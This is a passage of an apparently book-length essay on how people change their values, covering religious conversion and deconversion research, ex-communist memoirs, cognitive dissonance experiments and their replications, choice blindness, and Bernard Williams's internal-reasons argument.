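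McKinnon, in *The sociology of conversion narratives*, argues that the problem is more basic than faulty memory. Drawing on the philosopher Paul Ricoeur, he points out that any story needs a difficulty at the start and events that lead to an ending that makes sense of them. A story that ends with a religious conversion will naturally begin with some trouble and show early signs of interest in religion. Lofland and Stark's sequence of tension, seeking and a turning point follows the same pattern, so it may partly describe how people tell stories rather than how they convert. Someone who later left the faith would tell a different story about the same years.

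This weakens the evidence for tension and turning points more than the evidence for friendship. As Greil and Rudy note, people's memories of events are more reliable than their memories of feelings, and other witnesses can often confirm who introduced whom. Lofland and Stark also watched some of these friendships form. Converts have a motive to play friendship down, since believers would usually rather say they found the truth than that they followed a friend. When four fifths of the testimonies in a movement's own newspaper mention a friend or relative, the true share is unlikely to be much lower.

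### What the converts wanted

Social influence is the best-supported explanation of who joins a new religion and which one they choose. Of the six explanations, only this one has held up both in most of the groups studied and in a comparison with people who heard the same message but didn't join. Similar social influence brought people to Moon's Unification Church, Buddhist chanting and evangelical Christianity. These faiths contradict one another, so social influence can't be a reliable way to find religious or moral truth, although a particular convert may have found some. Moral insight is therefore a poor general explanation. Prior standards help explain who will listen, since people rarely join a religion whose teachings make no sense to them.

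It's less clear how many converts acquired new final values. Moon's followers promised recruits that they would be almost gods for eternity, and that those who joined early would be "in on the ground floor of something big". Merwin had wanted to be rich, Elmer to be a great inventor, and Bertha and Lester to be important servants of God. Each could have kept wanting to matter and come to believe, on their friends' word, that Moon's movement was the way to do it. In such cases social influence changed their beliefs about the world, and their values may have changed only later, as they came to love the group and its cause as ends in themselves.

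## What remains when believers leave a religion or a party?

Someone who joins a close-knit religious group gains friends and a doctrine together, so it is hard to tell which changed her. Someone who leaves may lose her friends, home and even her marriage. If she leaves anyway, something other than affection or self-interest probably moved her. Leaving also shows which of her values depended on the doctrine. A woman who gave to the poor only because God commanded it should stop when she no longer believes in God. If she keeps giving, she either cares about the poor for their own sake or has found another reason to help them.

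Leaving is a good test of what remains only for people who were once committed. *Deconversion* means leaving a religion, or a comparable system of belief, that one held sincerely. A man who stops going to a church he visited only at Christmas gives up very little, and his friends may have stopped going years before.

### Doubt, objection and drift

*Why Do Some Americans Leave Their Religion While Others Stay?* (Alper, Tevington and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 8,937 American adults. Those who had left their childhood religion rated the importance of 12 possible reasons for leaving. Among those who now have no religion, 51 per cent said that no longer believing the teachings was an extremely or very important reason. Smaller shares said the same about the religion not being important in their life (44 per cent), gradually drifting away (42 per cent), unhappiness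 with its teachings on social and political issues (38 per cent), and scandals involving clergy or religious leaders (34 per cent).

A woman who stops believing that Jesus rose from the dead has changed her mind about a question of fact. Her final values may be unchanged, and she would presumably return to the faith if someone could prove the resurrection to her.

A Catholic who leaves on moral grounds, because bishops protected abusive priests, may still believe every line of the creed. If he learned from his catechism that the strong must protect the weak, he is judging the Church by its own teaching. Another Catholic might leave because friends at university convinced him that women should be priests, and he is judging the Church by a standard he got elsewhere.

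People who drift away do so without reaching a conclusion or making a complaint. A student might move to another city, stop attending services, and notice at 30 that she hasn't prayed for years. If she once loved God for his own sake and now feels nothing, she has lost a final value without deciding to.

Many leavers give a mixture of reasons. The 12 percentages for people who now have no religion add up to 312, so each person chose about three reasons on average. The survey can't show which reason came first or why someone stopped believing.

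Few of these people think they gave up morality. Among former Protestants and Catholics who now have no religion, 81 per cent said an important reason was that they could be moral without one. They may have kept their moral values and decided that they did not need religion to live by them. But people whose moral values had changed might well give the same answer, since hardly anyone thinks their current values are immoral.

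Of those who went from a religion to none, 53 per cent did so before they turned 18 and another 36 per cent before they turned 30. A girl who stops calling herself a Methodist at 14 may never have adopted her parents' values.

### What the deconversion interviews add

Between 2002 and 2005, the psychologist of religion Heinz Streib and his colleagues studied 129 people in Germany and the United States who had left religious groups, along with 1,067 who still belonged to those groups. Streib (2012), in *Deconversion*, identifies five elements of the process: the loss of religious experiences, intellectual doubt, moral criticism, emotional suffering and withdrawal from the community. A survey about beliefs can easily miss the first, because a person may stop feeling God's presence in prayer long before doubting that God exists.

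The team interviewed 99 of the leavers at length. Thirty-seven had moved to another religious organisation, including 8 who chose a stricter or more oppositional one. The other 62 had joined nothing new, but only 29 had given up religion altogether. Another 24 still believed and practised in private, and 9 had taken up new beliefs or practices without joining a group. Most of the 99 had therefore left an institution but were still looking for much of what it had offered.

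Bielefeld University's project summary, *Deconversion*, describes one group who had typically joined a demanding religion in adolescence or early adulthood and left it later, sometimes after decades, feeling disappointed or deceived. Their disappointment makes sense only if they still wanted what the religion had promised. Others had grown up in a religion they found constricting and left as adolescents or young adults to make their own decisions. They also judged their religion, but by their wish for independence, which it had probably done little to encourage.

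### Which came first?

People who have already left can't reliably say when their views changed, so the best evidence comes from studies that began while they still belonged. Hui, Cheung and colleagues (2018), in *Psychological changes during faith exit*, followed 632 Chinese Protestants for three years, during which 188 left their faith. According to Jarrett (2018), in *What are the psychological effects of losing your religion?*, those who later left already valued conformity, tradition and benevolence less at the start than those who stayed, and self-direction, hedonism and power more. After they left, their values changed no differently from those of people who stayed, except that they came to value stimulation more.

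Most of the difference in values existed before anyone left. The lower score for benevolence is also evidence against the idea that people usually leave a church because they have become kinder than it is. Three years is too short to show whether the future leavers had once shared the other members' values or had never fully shared them.

Doubts about doctrine also appear early. *Characteristics, Predictors and Outcomes of Religious Deconversion* (Chen and Streib, 2026) uses data on 502 people, some of whom left their religion, from about eight years before and eight years after those departures. Before leaving, those who left were already less convinced than those who stayed that their religion's texts and teachings were true.

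Moral disagreement can also make people leave. In a study of young Americans from 2003 to 2013, described by The Society Pages, supporters of same-sex marriage left religious institutions much faster than opponents did. *The Deconversion as Conflict Hypothesis* (2025) calls such a clash "value misalignment" and describes it as one of the stronger but underdeveloped explanations of deconversion. The clash explains why someone leaves but not how they came to disagree. A teenager may support same-sex marriage because her church taught her to love her neighbour, or because everyone at school supports it.

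### How much of the religion stays behind

Daryl Van Tongeren, Nathan DeWall and their colleagues use the term *religious residue* for ways of thinking and behaving that persist after someone stops identifying as religious. In *Religious residue* (2021), they tested the idea on 3,071 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong, then 1,626 more in the same places, and finally 31,604 in New Zealand.

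In the first study reported in *People who have lost their religion show “residues” of religious past* (Young, 2020), believers rated themselves the most helpful to others, followed by former believers and then people who had never been religious. In the second, people could give part of their payment to Save the Children, and the three groups came in the same order. They could also volunteer to fill in another short survey, and among those who agreed, believers offered more time than either of the other groups.

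Young objects that all these people had first answered questions about religion, which may have reminded believers and former believers to be generous. The New Zealand study avoids much of this problem because it followed people's ordinary volunteering from 2009 to 2017. Those who lost their religion were much more likely to keep volunteering than to stop. But many people who had never been religious volunteered too. A woman who runs a food bank has friends there and people who rely on her, so she might keep running it whatever she believed about God.

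A Belgian study makes it possible to compare particular values. Saroglou, Karim and Day (2020), in *Personality and values of deconverts*, recruited adults through acquaintances and gave them a version of Schwartz's portrait questionnaire, scored from 1 to 6. The average scores for five of the values were:

| Value | Raised religious, still believe | Raised religious, no longer believe | Raised without religion, do not believe |
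|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 3.66 | 2.36 | 2.25 |
| Conformity | 3.50 | 3.05 | 2.94 |
| Benevolence | 5.31 | 5.23 | 5.12 |
| Universalism | 5.11 | 5.11 | 5.16 |
| Power | 2.37 | 2.32 | 2.61 |

Former believers' scores for tradition are 92 per cent of the way from believers' scores to those of people raised without religion. Part of this is true almost by definition, because one of the questionnaire's descriptions of tradition mentions following religious customs. On benevolence, former believers are in the middle, but the other two groups differ by only 0.19 points. Universalism, or concern for all people and for nature, hardly differs between the groups. Former believers' concern for other people cannot all be credited to a religious upbringing, because people who never had a religion also care about others.

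Young Americans who leave a religion seem to keep more of its values. Schwadel, Hardy and colleagues (2021), in *The values of religious nones, dones, and sacralized Americans*, used a survey that followed adolescents into their twenties. Those who left a religion still valued security, conformity and tradition more than those who had never had one, though less than those who stayed. *Religious Identity and Morality* (2021) found the same order in how strongly people endorsed moral concerns such as loyalty, authority and purity. According to The Conversation's *Faith still shapes morals and values even after people are done*, this lingering effect was strongest in former evangelical Protestants and faded over time. The Belgians were older on average and came from a mostly Catholic country, which may explain why they had kept less.

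People who leave a religion don't always end up between believers and people who were never religious. Gayman (2021) reports in *‘Residue effect’* that the young Americans who had left a religion valued self-direction, hedonism and achievement more than those who had never had one. *Religious Dones Become More Politically Liberal After Leaving Religion* (2025) combined eight samples with a total of 11,017 people. Adults who had left were more liberal than believers and, in the pooled adult samples, also more liberal than people who had never been religious. Some leavers may be reacting against what they were taught, in which case the religion influenced their values without passing on its own.

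The evidence that former believers keep traces of their religion is less consistent than early studies suggested. *Morality, Spirituality, and Residual Religion* (2026) compared 1,304 American adults and found no significant differences in cooperative moral values between believers, former believers and people who had never believed. Only 20 per cent of the former believers remembered having been deeply committed. If other samples are similar, much of this research concerns people who had little faith to begin with, and it may miss how much devout people keep and give up when they leave.

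### Writers who left communism

Communism in the 1930s required as much devotion as any strict religion. In *The God That Failed* (1949), edited by the British politician Richard Crossman, six writers explained in detail how and why they had embraced communism and then rejected it.

The Hungarian-born novelist Arthur Koestler joined the German Communist Party at the end of 1931. The Depression had put millions out of work, and he was enraged that producers were destroying food to keep prices up while people went hungry. He then travelled through the Soviet Union and saw the famine in Ukraine, but he learned to regard whatever shocked him as a relic of the past and whatever he liked as a sign of the future, and he stayed in the party.

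In 1937 Koestler spent about three months in one of Franco's prisons in Spain, expecting to be shot. He came out convinced that no one may treat human beings as units in a political sum. Soon afterwards he learned that the Soviet police had arrested people close to him. They accused one of them, a friend who designed pottery, of hiding swastikas in the pattern on her teacups, a charge he knew was absurd. He left the party in 1938 but still thought of the Soviet Union as the workers' state until it signed a pact with Nazi Germany in August 1939.

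Koestler seems to have been moved by a value first, and the facts then affected him as they had not before. That value may not have been new. He had joined the Communist Party because he was angry on behalf of hungry people, and the party had taught him to put that feeling aside for the sake of the future. In the 1950s he campaigned against the death penalty in Britain.

Ignazio Silone, who helped found the Italian Communist Party, broke with it over honesty. At a meeting in Moscow in 1927, the leaders of the international movement asked him to condemn a document by Leon Trotsky that he had not been allowed to read. The other delegates hadn't read it either. He refused, and Stalin withdrew the motion because it was not unanimous. On the way home, Silone read in a newspaper that the meeting had condemned Trotsky anyway. The party expelled him in 1931. He remained a socialist, and wrote that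 his faith in socialism had returned to what it was when he first rebelled against the treatment of the poor in his native Abruzzo.

The American journalist Louis Fischer never joined the Communist Party but defended the Soviet Union for years. He called the event that finally makes a sympathiser break away a "Kronstadt", after the naval base where the Bolsheviks crushed a sailors' revolt in 1921. Fischer knew about the purges of the 1930s but kept quiet in public, partly because the Soviet Union was arming the Spanish Republic against Franco. His own Kronstadt was the Nazi-Soviet pact of 1939. He came to think he had been wrong to expect a better world from people who let the end justify any means, and he turned to Gandhi.

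Every communist learned of the Nazi-Soviet pact in the same week, and many stayed. A member who cared most about the survival of the Soviet state could see it as a clever way to gain time. Fischer couldn't, because opposition to fascism had kept him loyal. The news made him leave only because of what he already valued.

Whittaker Chambers had been a courier for Soviet intelligence in the United States, and he became famous in 1948 for accusing Alger Hiss, a former State Department official, of having been a communist agent. In his memoir *Witness* (1952), he traces his break with communism to a morning when he noticed his small daughter's ear as she ate. He thought that only a designer could have made something so intricate, but he pushed the thought away. He also read about Soviet labour camps and learned of the purges, and in 1938 he went into hiding with his family. By then he believed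 in God, and he thought he was leaving the winning side for the losing one.

Chambers probably acquired a new final value, since he came to want to serve God as an end in itself. His daughter's ear is weak evidence for God, because biologists can explain ears without a designer. His love for her may have mattered more, and he had loved her while he was still a communist. He kept the conviction that history is a struggle between two faiths and that a person must be ready to die for one of them.

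### Deutscher's objection

Isaac Deutscher, later Trotsky's biographer, reviewed *The God That Failed* in 1950. The Polish Communist Party had expelled him in 1932, but he was still a Marxist. He observed that nearly all ex-communists first broke with the party to save the communist ideal from the people who were betraying it, and that many later abandoned the ideal too. In his view, the typical ex-communist had transferred his belief in the party's infallibility to himself. Deutscher called him "an inverted Stalinist", who still divided the world into good and evil but had switched which side was which.

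If Deutscher is right, a way of thinking can survive the loss of both the doctrine and the values it served. Chambers fits this description fairly well, but Silone doesn't, since he distrusted the Catholic Church and the other Italian parties almost as much as the Communist Party he had left. The charge of sectarian thinking is also too easy to make, because someone without that habit of mind can condemn Stalin without reservation for having huge numbers of innocent people shot or sent to camps. Deutscher had kept the doctrine himself, so he had a reason to prefer leavers who did the same.

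His account of the order of events is more useful than his diagnosis. A person may leave to defend a value, and then gradually lose that value among new friends and enemies. Someone who met an ex-communist ten years after the break could mistake a later change for the reason he left.

### The people who wrote nothing

These memoirs are a poor sample. The six contributors to *The God That Failed* were all professional writers. Fischer and André Gide had never joined the party, and Stephen Spender had belonged for only a few weeks. Like converts, they wrote already knowing how their stories ended. They could also leave things out. In the 1990s the historians Dario Biocca and Mauro Canali published police files which, they argue, show that Silone informed for the Fascist police until 1930. Other scholars dispute this, and his essay doesn't mention working for the police.

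In 1953 Hannah Arendt distinguished *ex-communists*, who made their break the centre of their lives, from *former communists*, who went on to something else. The second group was surely much larger. The British party lost about a quarter of its roughly 33,000 members in the two years after Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin and Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956, and few of those who left published an account. Some must have left in outrage, and others may have stopped paying their dues out of boredom. People who drift away have no dramatic break to describe, so memoirs make deconversion look more principled than it usually is.

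### Old standards or new values?

Committed people who leave a religion or party for a reason they can state mostly judge it by values they already held. Sometimes the institution taught them those values, as when a Catholic uses the catechism to condemn his bishops. The communist party more often attracted people who already had the values they later judged it by. Koestler was angry about hunger and Silone about injustice before either joined, and both left when they saw the party do the kind of thing that had driven them to join.

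Final values do sometimes change, but the evidence points mainly to slow change before or after the break. In studies from Hong Kong and elsewhere, people who later left their religion may already have cared less about tradition than their fellow members did. The respect for authority that remains from an evangelical childhood seems to fade over the years. Drift and new company explain these changes at least as well as reasoning does. Of these cases, Chambers comes closest to reasoning his way to a new final value, but his argument, that his daughter's ear must have been designed, was a bad one.

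## Do people change their values to fit what they have already done?

Chambers published the story of his daughter's ear fourteen years after he left communism, when he was famous as an enemy of the party. He had strong motives to believe he had been right to leave. Those motives could have shaped his convictions and his memories, but a memoir can't show whether they did. Psychologists have therefore tried to produce self-justification by getting people to act against their opinions and checking whether their opinions change.

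### Discomfort or inference?

The American psychologist Leon Festinger proposed the theory of *cognitive dissonance* in 1957. Dissonance is the discomfort people feel when two of their beliefs conflict, such as "I think this is dull" and "I told someone it was fun". People can't undo what they did, so the easiest way to remove the discomfort may be to change their opinion.

The theory predicts that a man who lies for a small bribe will change his opinion more than one who lies for a large bribe, because he has less of an excuse. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, suppose that dissonance depends on the fraction *D* ÷ (*D* + *C*), where *D* is the total of everything that clashes with an act and *C* is the total of everything that supports it. If a lie clashes with a man's opinion by 3 units, a small bribe that counts for 1 unit in favour gives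 a fraction of 3/4, and a large bribe that counts for 9 gives 1/4. The units are invented, but for the same lie, a larger bribe always gives a smaller fraction.

Daryl Bem made the same prediction in the 1960s without assuming that people feel any discomfort. According to his *self-perception theory*, people often don't know their own attitudes very well and work them out from their behaviour, as an onlooker would. An onlooker who hears a man praise a task for a dollar will probably think he liked it, because a dollar is little reason to lie. If the man got twenty dollars, the onlooker will think he said it for the money. Bem thought the man reaches the same conclusions about himself.

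The theories disagree about what would prevent the change. If discomfort drives the change, people who can blame their discomfort on something else should keep their opinions. Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper tested this in 1974 by giving students a dummy pill before they wrote an essay against their own views. Students who believed the pill would make them tense showed little of the usual change. This favours dissonance theory, though each group had only about ten students.

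Self-perception theory applies to people with vague opinions, who may need to look at their own behaviour to find out what they think. People with firm opinions already know, so of the two theories, only dissonance gives much reason to expect people to revise a value they hold deeply.

### A dollar for a lie

Festinger and Carlsmith had male students at Stanford University spend half an hour repeatedly filling a tray with spools and emptying it, then another half hour turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then told some of them that his usual assistant was away. He offered them either one dollar or twenty (more than $200 in today's money) to tell the next student, a young woman secretly working for him, that the tasks had been enjoyable. Afterwards an interviewer, supposedly from a separate study, asked all the men how enjoyable the tasks were, on a scale from −5 to +5.

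The control group, who had not lied to anyone, averaged −0.45. The men who had lied for twenty dollars averaged −0.05, and those who had lied for one dollar averaged +1.35. Each group had 20 men. Recordings of the conversations showed that the twenty-dollar men had been, if anything, slightly more persuasive, which is evidence against the explanation that the one-dollar men had convinced themselves by arguing harder.

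The researchers left out 11 other men, some of whom had guessed the purpose of the experiment. Four from the one-dollar group had refused the job, told the woman the truth or planned to phone her and tell her, while two from the twenty-dollar group had refused the job. These men were probably the least likely to talk themselves into enjoying the pegs, so leaving them out may have exaggerated the effect. The experiment also showed a change only in the men's opinion of an hour spent turning pegs, which is not something they cared about much.

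### A test that finds change where there is none

A second classic method measures how people's ratings change after they make a choice. In 1956 Jack Brehm asked women to rate household goods, let them choose one of two as a gift, and then asked them to rate the goods again. They rated the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists took this "spreading" as evidence that people come to prefer what they have chosen, and repeated the experiment many times.

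Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that people's ratings of a chosen and a rejected item can spread apart after the choice even if nobody's preferences change. For example, a woman might always like a lamp at exactly 6 and a toaster at exactly 4, but give each a rating that is one point too high or one point too low, with equal chances. To make the choice difficult, the experimenter offers her two items that she rated the same. The lamp and the toaster can tie only at 5, when she has rated the lamp too low and the toaster too high. She chooses the lamp because she likes it more. When she rates them again, her ratings average 6 for the lamp and 4 for the toaster. The lamp seems to have gained a point and the toaster to have lost one, but her choice only revealed the preference she already had.

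Chen and Risen also found spreading when people made their choice *after* the second rating, too late for the choice to have caused it. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, reply that Chen and Risen's general proof is mathematically incorrect, although the result can hold under narrower conditions. The lamp and toaster example meets such conditions, so it stands. More importantly, Alós-Ferrer and Shi point out that spreading also appears in designs without the flaw, including "blind" choices, which can't reveal a preference because people make them without seeing the options. The most reasonable view seems to be the one in the title of a 2014 paper, *Choice both affects and reflects preferences*. Choosing probably changes preferences a little, but the older experiments can't show how much.

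### Thirty-nine laboratories

By the 1970s most researchers had stopped using bribes and were asking students to write essays arguing for something they opposed. They either reminded the students that they could refuse or told them to write. Students who felt free to refuse would have no excuse for what they wrote, so dissonance theorists expected them to change their opinions more.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this on a far larger scale. Their model was an experiment from 1983 that had found an enormous effect with ten people in each group. They recruited 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries and analysed the answers of 3,822. In most places the students wrote in favour of higher tuition fees, and believed that a university committee would read their arguments. A third group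 suggested other subjects for a committee to look into. The averages were:

| Group | Felt free to refuse (1–9) | Change in attitude to the policy | Felt conflicted (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for it, reminded they could refuse | 6.50 | +1.00 | 2.61 |
| Argued for it, simply told to write | 4.44 | +0.97 | 2.66 |
| Wrote about something else, reminded they could refuse | 6.91 | +0.47 | 1.89 |

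The reminder made students feel freer but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. Writing the essay had a small effect, about a quarter to a third of a standard deviation. Students who had freely argued for the policy still opposed it on average, scoring 2.60 on a scale from 1 to 9 where 5 was neutral.

Vaidis and colleagues note that the essay writers felt more conflicted than the others, as dissonance theory predicts and self-perception theory does not. But among those who had freely argued for the policy, the most conflicted students ended up less in favour of it, which does not fit well with the idea that people change their minds to relieve the conflict. The students may have found some of their own arguments convincing, in which case the effect is persuasion and has little to do with self-justification.

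Critics objected that the students who had been told to write still felt fairly free, so they may have felt dissonance too. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) replies that such groups had reported feeling even freer in nine earlier studies, which still counted as support for the theory. The replicators don't claim to have refuted dissonance, since they tested only one method, and not the one with the bribes. But they surveyed about a hundred earlier essay experiments and found only three that averaged more than 50 people per group. Small samples often produce large effects by luck, and journals are more likely to publish those.

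### The flood that did not come

The most famous evidence for dissonance comes from outside the laboratory. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that she received messages from extraterrestrials. She announced that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. Festinger, Henry Riecken, Stanley Schachter and several paid observers joined her group, posing as believers. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), they reported that after the saucers failed to come, Martin received a message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. They wrote that committed members kept their faith and that the group, which had made little effort to win converts, began to seek them eagerly.

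Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, compared the book with Festinger's newly opened papers and with UFO magazines of the time. He found plenty of recruiting before the predicted date. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's main followers, had published the prophecy in a magazine and announced a book of her teachings. The researchers' notes describe "real proselytizing, working, pounding, and forcing" during a visit by some local boys. After the date, the group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told another magazine that she had not really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. None of the 24 volumes of teachings that her later followers compiled defends the prediction.

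The observers also influenced the group they were studying. One of them claimed to receive messages from space. The group revered Riecken as "Brother Henry", and on the crucial night he made a sarcastic remark about one of Martin's messages and walked out. Laughead followed, and Riecken told him he was struggling with his faith and asked for help. Laughead replied that he had given up just about everything and added, "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken went back inside and declared that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and began writing the message about the cancelled flood.

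Laughead's answer is a perfect expression of self-justification, but a researcher had asked him for reassurance.

Kelly concludes that the three authors misled their readers on purpose. Baggio and Amouroux (2026), in *When Criticism Fails*, accept that the book may well be distorted but think the archive can't establish intent. They cite notes in which Riecken tells members that he gets no messages, and suggest that his 4 a.m. outburst came from tiredness and irritation. Intent matters more for the researchers' reputations than for the evidence, because Riecken helped to bring about the reaction that the book presents as the believers' own, whether or not he meant to.

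Later studies of failed prophecies don't support the claim either. Kelly recounts that researchers who followed a Pentecostal group in the early 1960s did not find the predicted burst of recruiting, and that a Baha'i group studied in 1983 lost members and enthusiasm. The historian Aaron Gulyas objects in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* that Kelly pays too little attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to UFO belief deepened. Kelly answers that a general belief in aliens is not belief in the prophecy. Both are right. Martin and the Laugheads did something quite ordinary when they gave up a factual claim about a date and kept the cause they had cared about before it.

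### Defending answers they never gave

Experiments on *choice blindness*, in which people fail to notice that someone has swapped the result of their choice, give stronger evidence that people adjust their attitudes to fit what they think they have done. Johansson (2013) and his colleagues asked people which of two faces was more attractive, then used a card trick to hand them the other one. People noticed no more than a third of the swaps. When they later chose between the same faces, they were more likely to pick the one they had first rejected. The experiment avoids the flaw that Chen and Risen found, because the trick determined which face people thought they had chosen, regardless of which they preferred.

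Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) tried a similar trick on moral opinions. They asked 160 people in Sweden to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a clipboard, for example that governments should be allowed to monitor e-mail and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism. When people turned the page, a patch stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed reversed versions of two statements. The ratings did not change, so someone who had strongly supported surveillance now appeared to strongly oppose it. The researchers then asked people to explain their answers. Sixty-nine per cent accepted at least one reversal, and about half argued clearly for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

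In 2018 Strandberg and colleagues tested whether such reversals last. They secretly altered people's answers on political issues in two experiments, with 140 and 232 participants. In the first, people corrected about half of the alterations. Participants' attitudes shifted towards the false answers, and the shift was still present a week later. The researchers had asked some people only to confirm their answers and others to give reasons too, and the shift was considerably larger in those who gave reasons.

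Self-perception explains these results better than dissonance does. People who haven't noticed that their answer was swapped have no conflict to feel uncomfortable about. They see an answer that seems to be theirs, assume they had reasons for it, and come up with some. Producing those reasons then moved people's views further. So a change can start from a bad or accidental cause, and the person's own arguments can then strengthen it.

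These were mostly opinions about policy, and many people have mixed feelings about surveillance. Nobody has shown that the clipboard trick could get a pacifist to defend war. Outside an experiment, people are also seldom wrong about which side they took a minute ago.

### Judgements that outlive their reasons

In the reverse case, which Haidt calls *moral dumbfounding*, people keep a judgement even when their reasons for it fail. In 2000 he, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy gave 30 students his story of Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together once, and an interviewer politely rebutted each reason the students gave for their judgement. The researchers also offered the students two dollars to sign a paper that sold their souls but stated that it was not a binding contract. Most refused, and many couldn't say why.

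If people keep a judgement after losing a reason for it, the judgement did not rest on that reason alone. This applies the test from the withdrawn fish research to arguments. The test works only if people accept that the reason has gone, but Edward Royzman and colleagues (2015) found that many participants doubted that sex between siblings could be as harmless as described in the story, so they still had a reason to condemn it. The philosopher Daniel Jacobson adds that the couple took a serious risk, which was reckless even if no harm came of it.

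Cillian McHugh and colleagues defended the idea of dumbfounding in 2020. They found that people who agreed with a written principle about harm often hadn't mentioned it themselves and didn't apply it consistently to other cases. Some people probably condemn Julie and Mark without a reason, and others have a good reason they can't put into words under questioning. What people in either group say is a poor guide to why they judge as they do.

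### What a story of persuasion is worth

People who say an argument changed their values may be sincere, and the argument may be good, but their account is weak evidence that the argument caused the change. The people with the altered clipboards also gave sincere reasons for opinions they had never expressed. A convert who cites doctrine, an ex-communist who cites the purges and a new vegetarian who cites Singer could all be explaining a change that began with a friend, a disappointment or an act they wanted to defend.

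This affects some of the earlier evidence much more than the rest. Clarkson's story of the road near Wades Mill depends on his own later account, while the falls in meat purchases at Riverside come from an experiment with purchase records. Letters and diaries from before a change are also better evidence than memoirs written after it. Arguments may still work often, but a persuasive story isn't enough to establish whether a particular one did.

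Self-justification may also depend on standards a person already holds. Festinger and Carlsmith assume that a man who thinks a task dull will normally say so, "at least in our culture". In a society that valued courtesy over candour, praising the task to a stranger might have caused no dissonance. Elliot Aronson, who had studied under Festinger, argued that dissonance is strongest when an act threatens people's view of themselves as decent and sensible. On that account, the wish to be consistent or honest is a standard the person already holds, and someone without any such standard could lie for a dollar and feel no pressure to change.

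A person can satisfy such a standard by admitting the fault or by explaining it away, and explaining it away often leaves the final value unchanged. FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance*, an open textbook, describes a meat eater called Paul who might convince himself that "ethical meat" doesn't really harm animals. He would be distorting a factual belief so that he could keep caring about animals while eating them. Slaveholders who insisted that their slaves were content did much the same, since they would not have needed that belief if they cared nothing about cruelty.

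## Do people revise values only by standards they already hold?

Many people who gave up a value for a reason judged it by another value they already held. Quakers who freed their slaves had long professed pacifism, and Silone left the Communist Party over the kind of injustice that had led him to join it. Some philosophers think this is all but unavoidable, because reasoning about what to do has to start from something a person already cares about. The dispute is about whether reasoning can lead people to a value that nothing in their earlier outlook supported, since nobody doubts that a brain injury or a new circle of friends can change values in other ways.

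### Williams on reasons

The English philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known modern version of this view, which goes back to David Hume, in *Internal and external reasons* (1979). He uses "motivational set" to mean everything that can move a person to act, including desires, loyalties, projects, emotional reactions and habits of judging things good or bad. Much of it may be unselfish. In his view, someone has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them from that set to a motive for doing it. A man who wants a gin and tonic has no reason to drink the petrol he mistakes for gin, because his motive depends on a false belief.

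Williams's main example is Owen Wingrave, the hero of a Henry James story, whose family of soldiers insists that he join the army. Owen hates everything about military life. If his relatives say that he has a reason to enlist whatever he wants, they are claiming that there is an *external* reason. Williams argues that there are none:

1. If something is a reason to act, a person could act on it, and it would then help to explain what they did.
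2. An external reason can't explain an action by itself, because it is supposed to hold even for people with no motive to act on it. Owen would first have to believe in it.
3. Believing in it would give him a new motive. To show that the reason was real, he would have to get that motive by thinking correctly, and not because a rousing speech had carried him away.
4. Correct thinking about what to do has to start from motives he already has.
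5. If it could lead from those motives to the army, he had an internal reason all along. If it couldn't, he had no reason to enlist.

Williams accepts that Owen's eloquent relatives might talk him into joining the army. Owen would then have new values, but he would not have reached them by reasoning.

### Can anything refute the thesis?

Williams has a broad view of deliberation. It includes finding time for two things one wants, deciding which of two loyalties matters more, and working out what would make an evening entertaining. It also includes vividly imagining an outcome, which can create or destroy a desire. He sees "no fixed boundaries on the continuum from rational thought to inspiration and conversion".

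He considers this vagueness a merit, since real thinking is often vague, but it makes his view hard to test. Suppose a voter hears an immigrant's story and starts to care about immigrants. A defender of the view can say that the voter used his imagination on concerns he already had. If nobody can find such a concern, the defender can say that the story moved the voter without any reasoning on his part. The defender can keep the view in either case, much as people could keep the claim that tastes never change despite the example of the heroin addict.

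One can test the claim that people revise values only by standards they already hold by naming the earlier standard before the change happens and saying which way it points. The Quaker case supports the claim, because critics were citing pacifism and simplicity against slavery decades before most Quaker owners gave up slaveholding. Singer's readers offer weaker support, since two people with much the same values could respond differently to his argument, one by giving up a new coat and the other by rejecting his principle.

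The view that people revise values only by standards they already hold has a strict version and a loose one. On the strict version, a person's old values, together with the facts, require the new one. On the loose version, the old values only give the reasoning somewhere to start. Adults care about so many things that the loose version is almost certain to fit any adult's change of values, so its fit with the cases is little evidence for it.

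### Could reason supply a value by itself?

Followers of Kant think that Williams assumes too much at step 4. Korsgaard (1986), in *Skepticism about practical reason*, argues that to show that reason cannot motivate us, one must first show that it contains no principles about how to act. If it does contain some, a rational person can act on them, and someone they do not motivate is being irrational.

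That is a fair reply to Williams, but she still has to identify the principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008), she holds that rational agents act consistently on general principles that make up their idea of who they are. George Fitzhugh, who wanted to extend slavery to white workers, could have met that requirement. In later work she argued that people who value anything must value their own humanity, and therefore everybody else's. Singer's patriot would object to the last step, since he can accept that everyone may put their own country first.

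Michael Smith makes the bolder claim that if people knew all the facts and removed every conflict among their desires, they would all want the same things, whatever they had wanted at the start. Richard Joyce accepts much of Smith's account of reasons but denies that people would converge, because what they end up wanting depends on what they wanted before. One man might like bullfighting a little and hate cruelty a lot, while another loves bullfighting and only slightly dislikes cruelty. Both know all the relevant facts. If each removes the conflict by dropping his weaker desire, they end up further apart than they started. Smith could reply that the second man has more reasoning to do, but he would have to say what that reasoning is.

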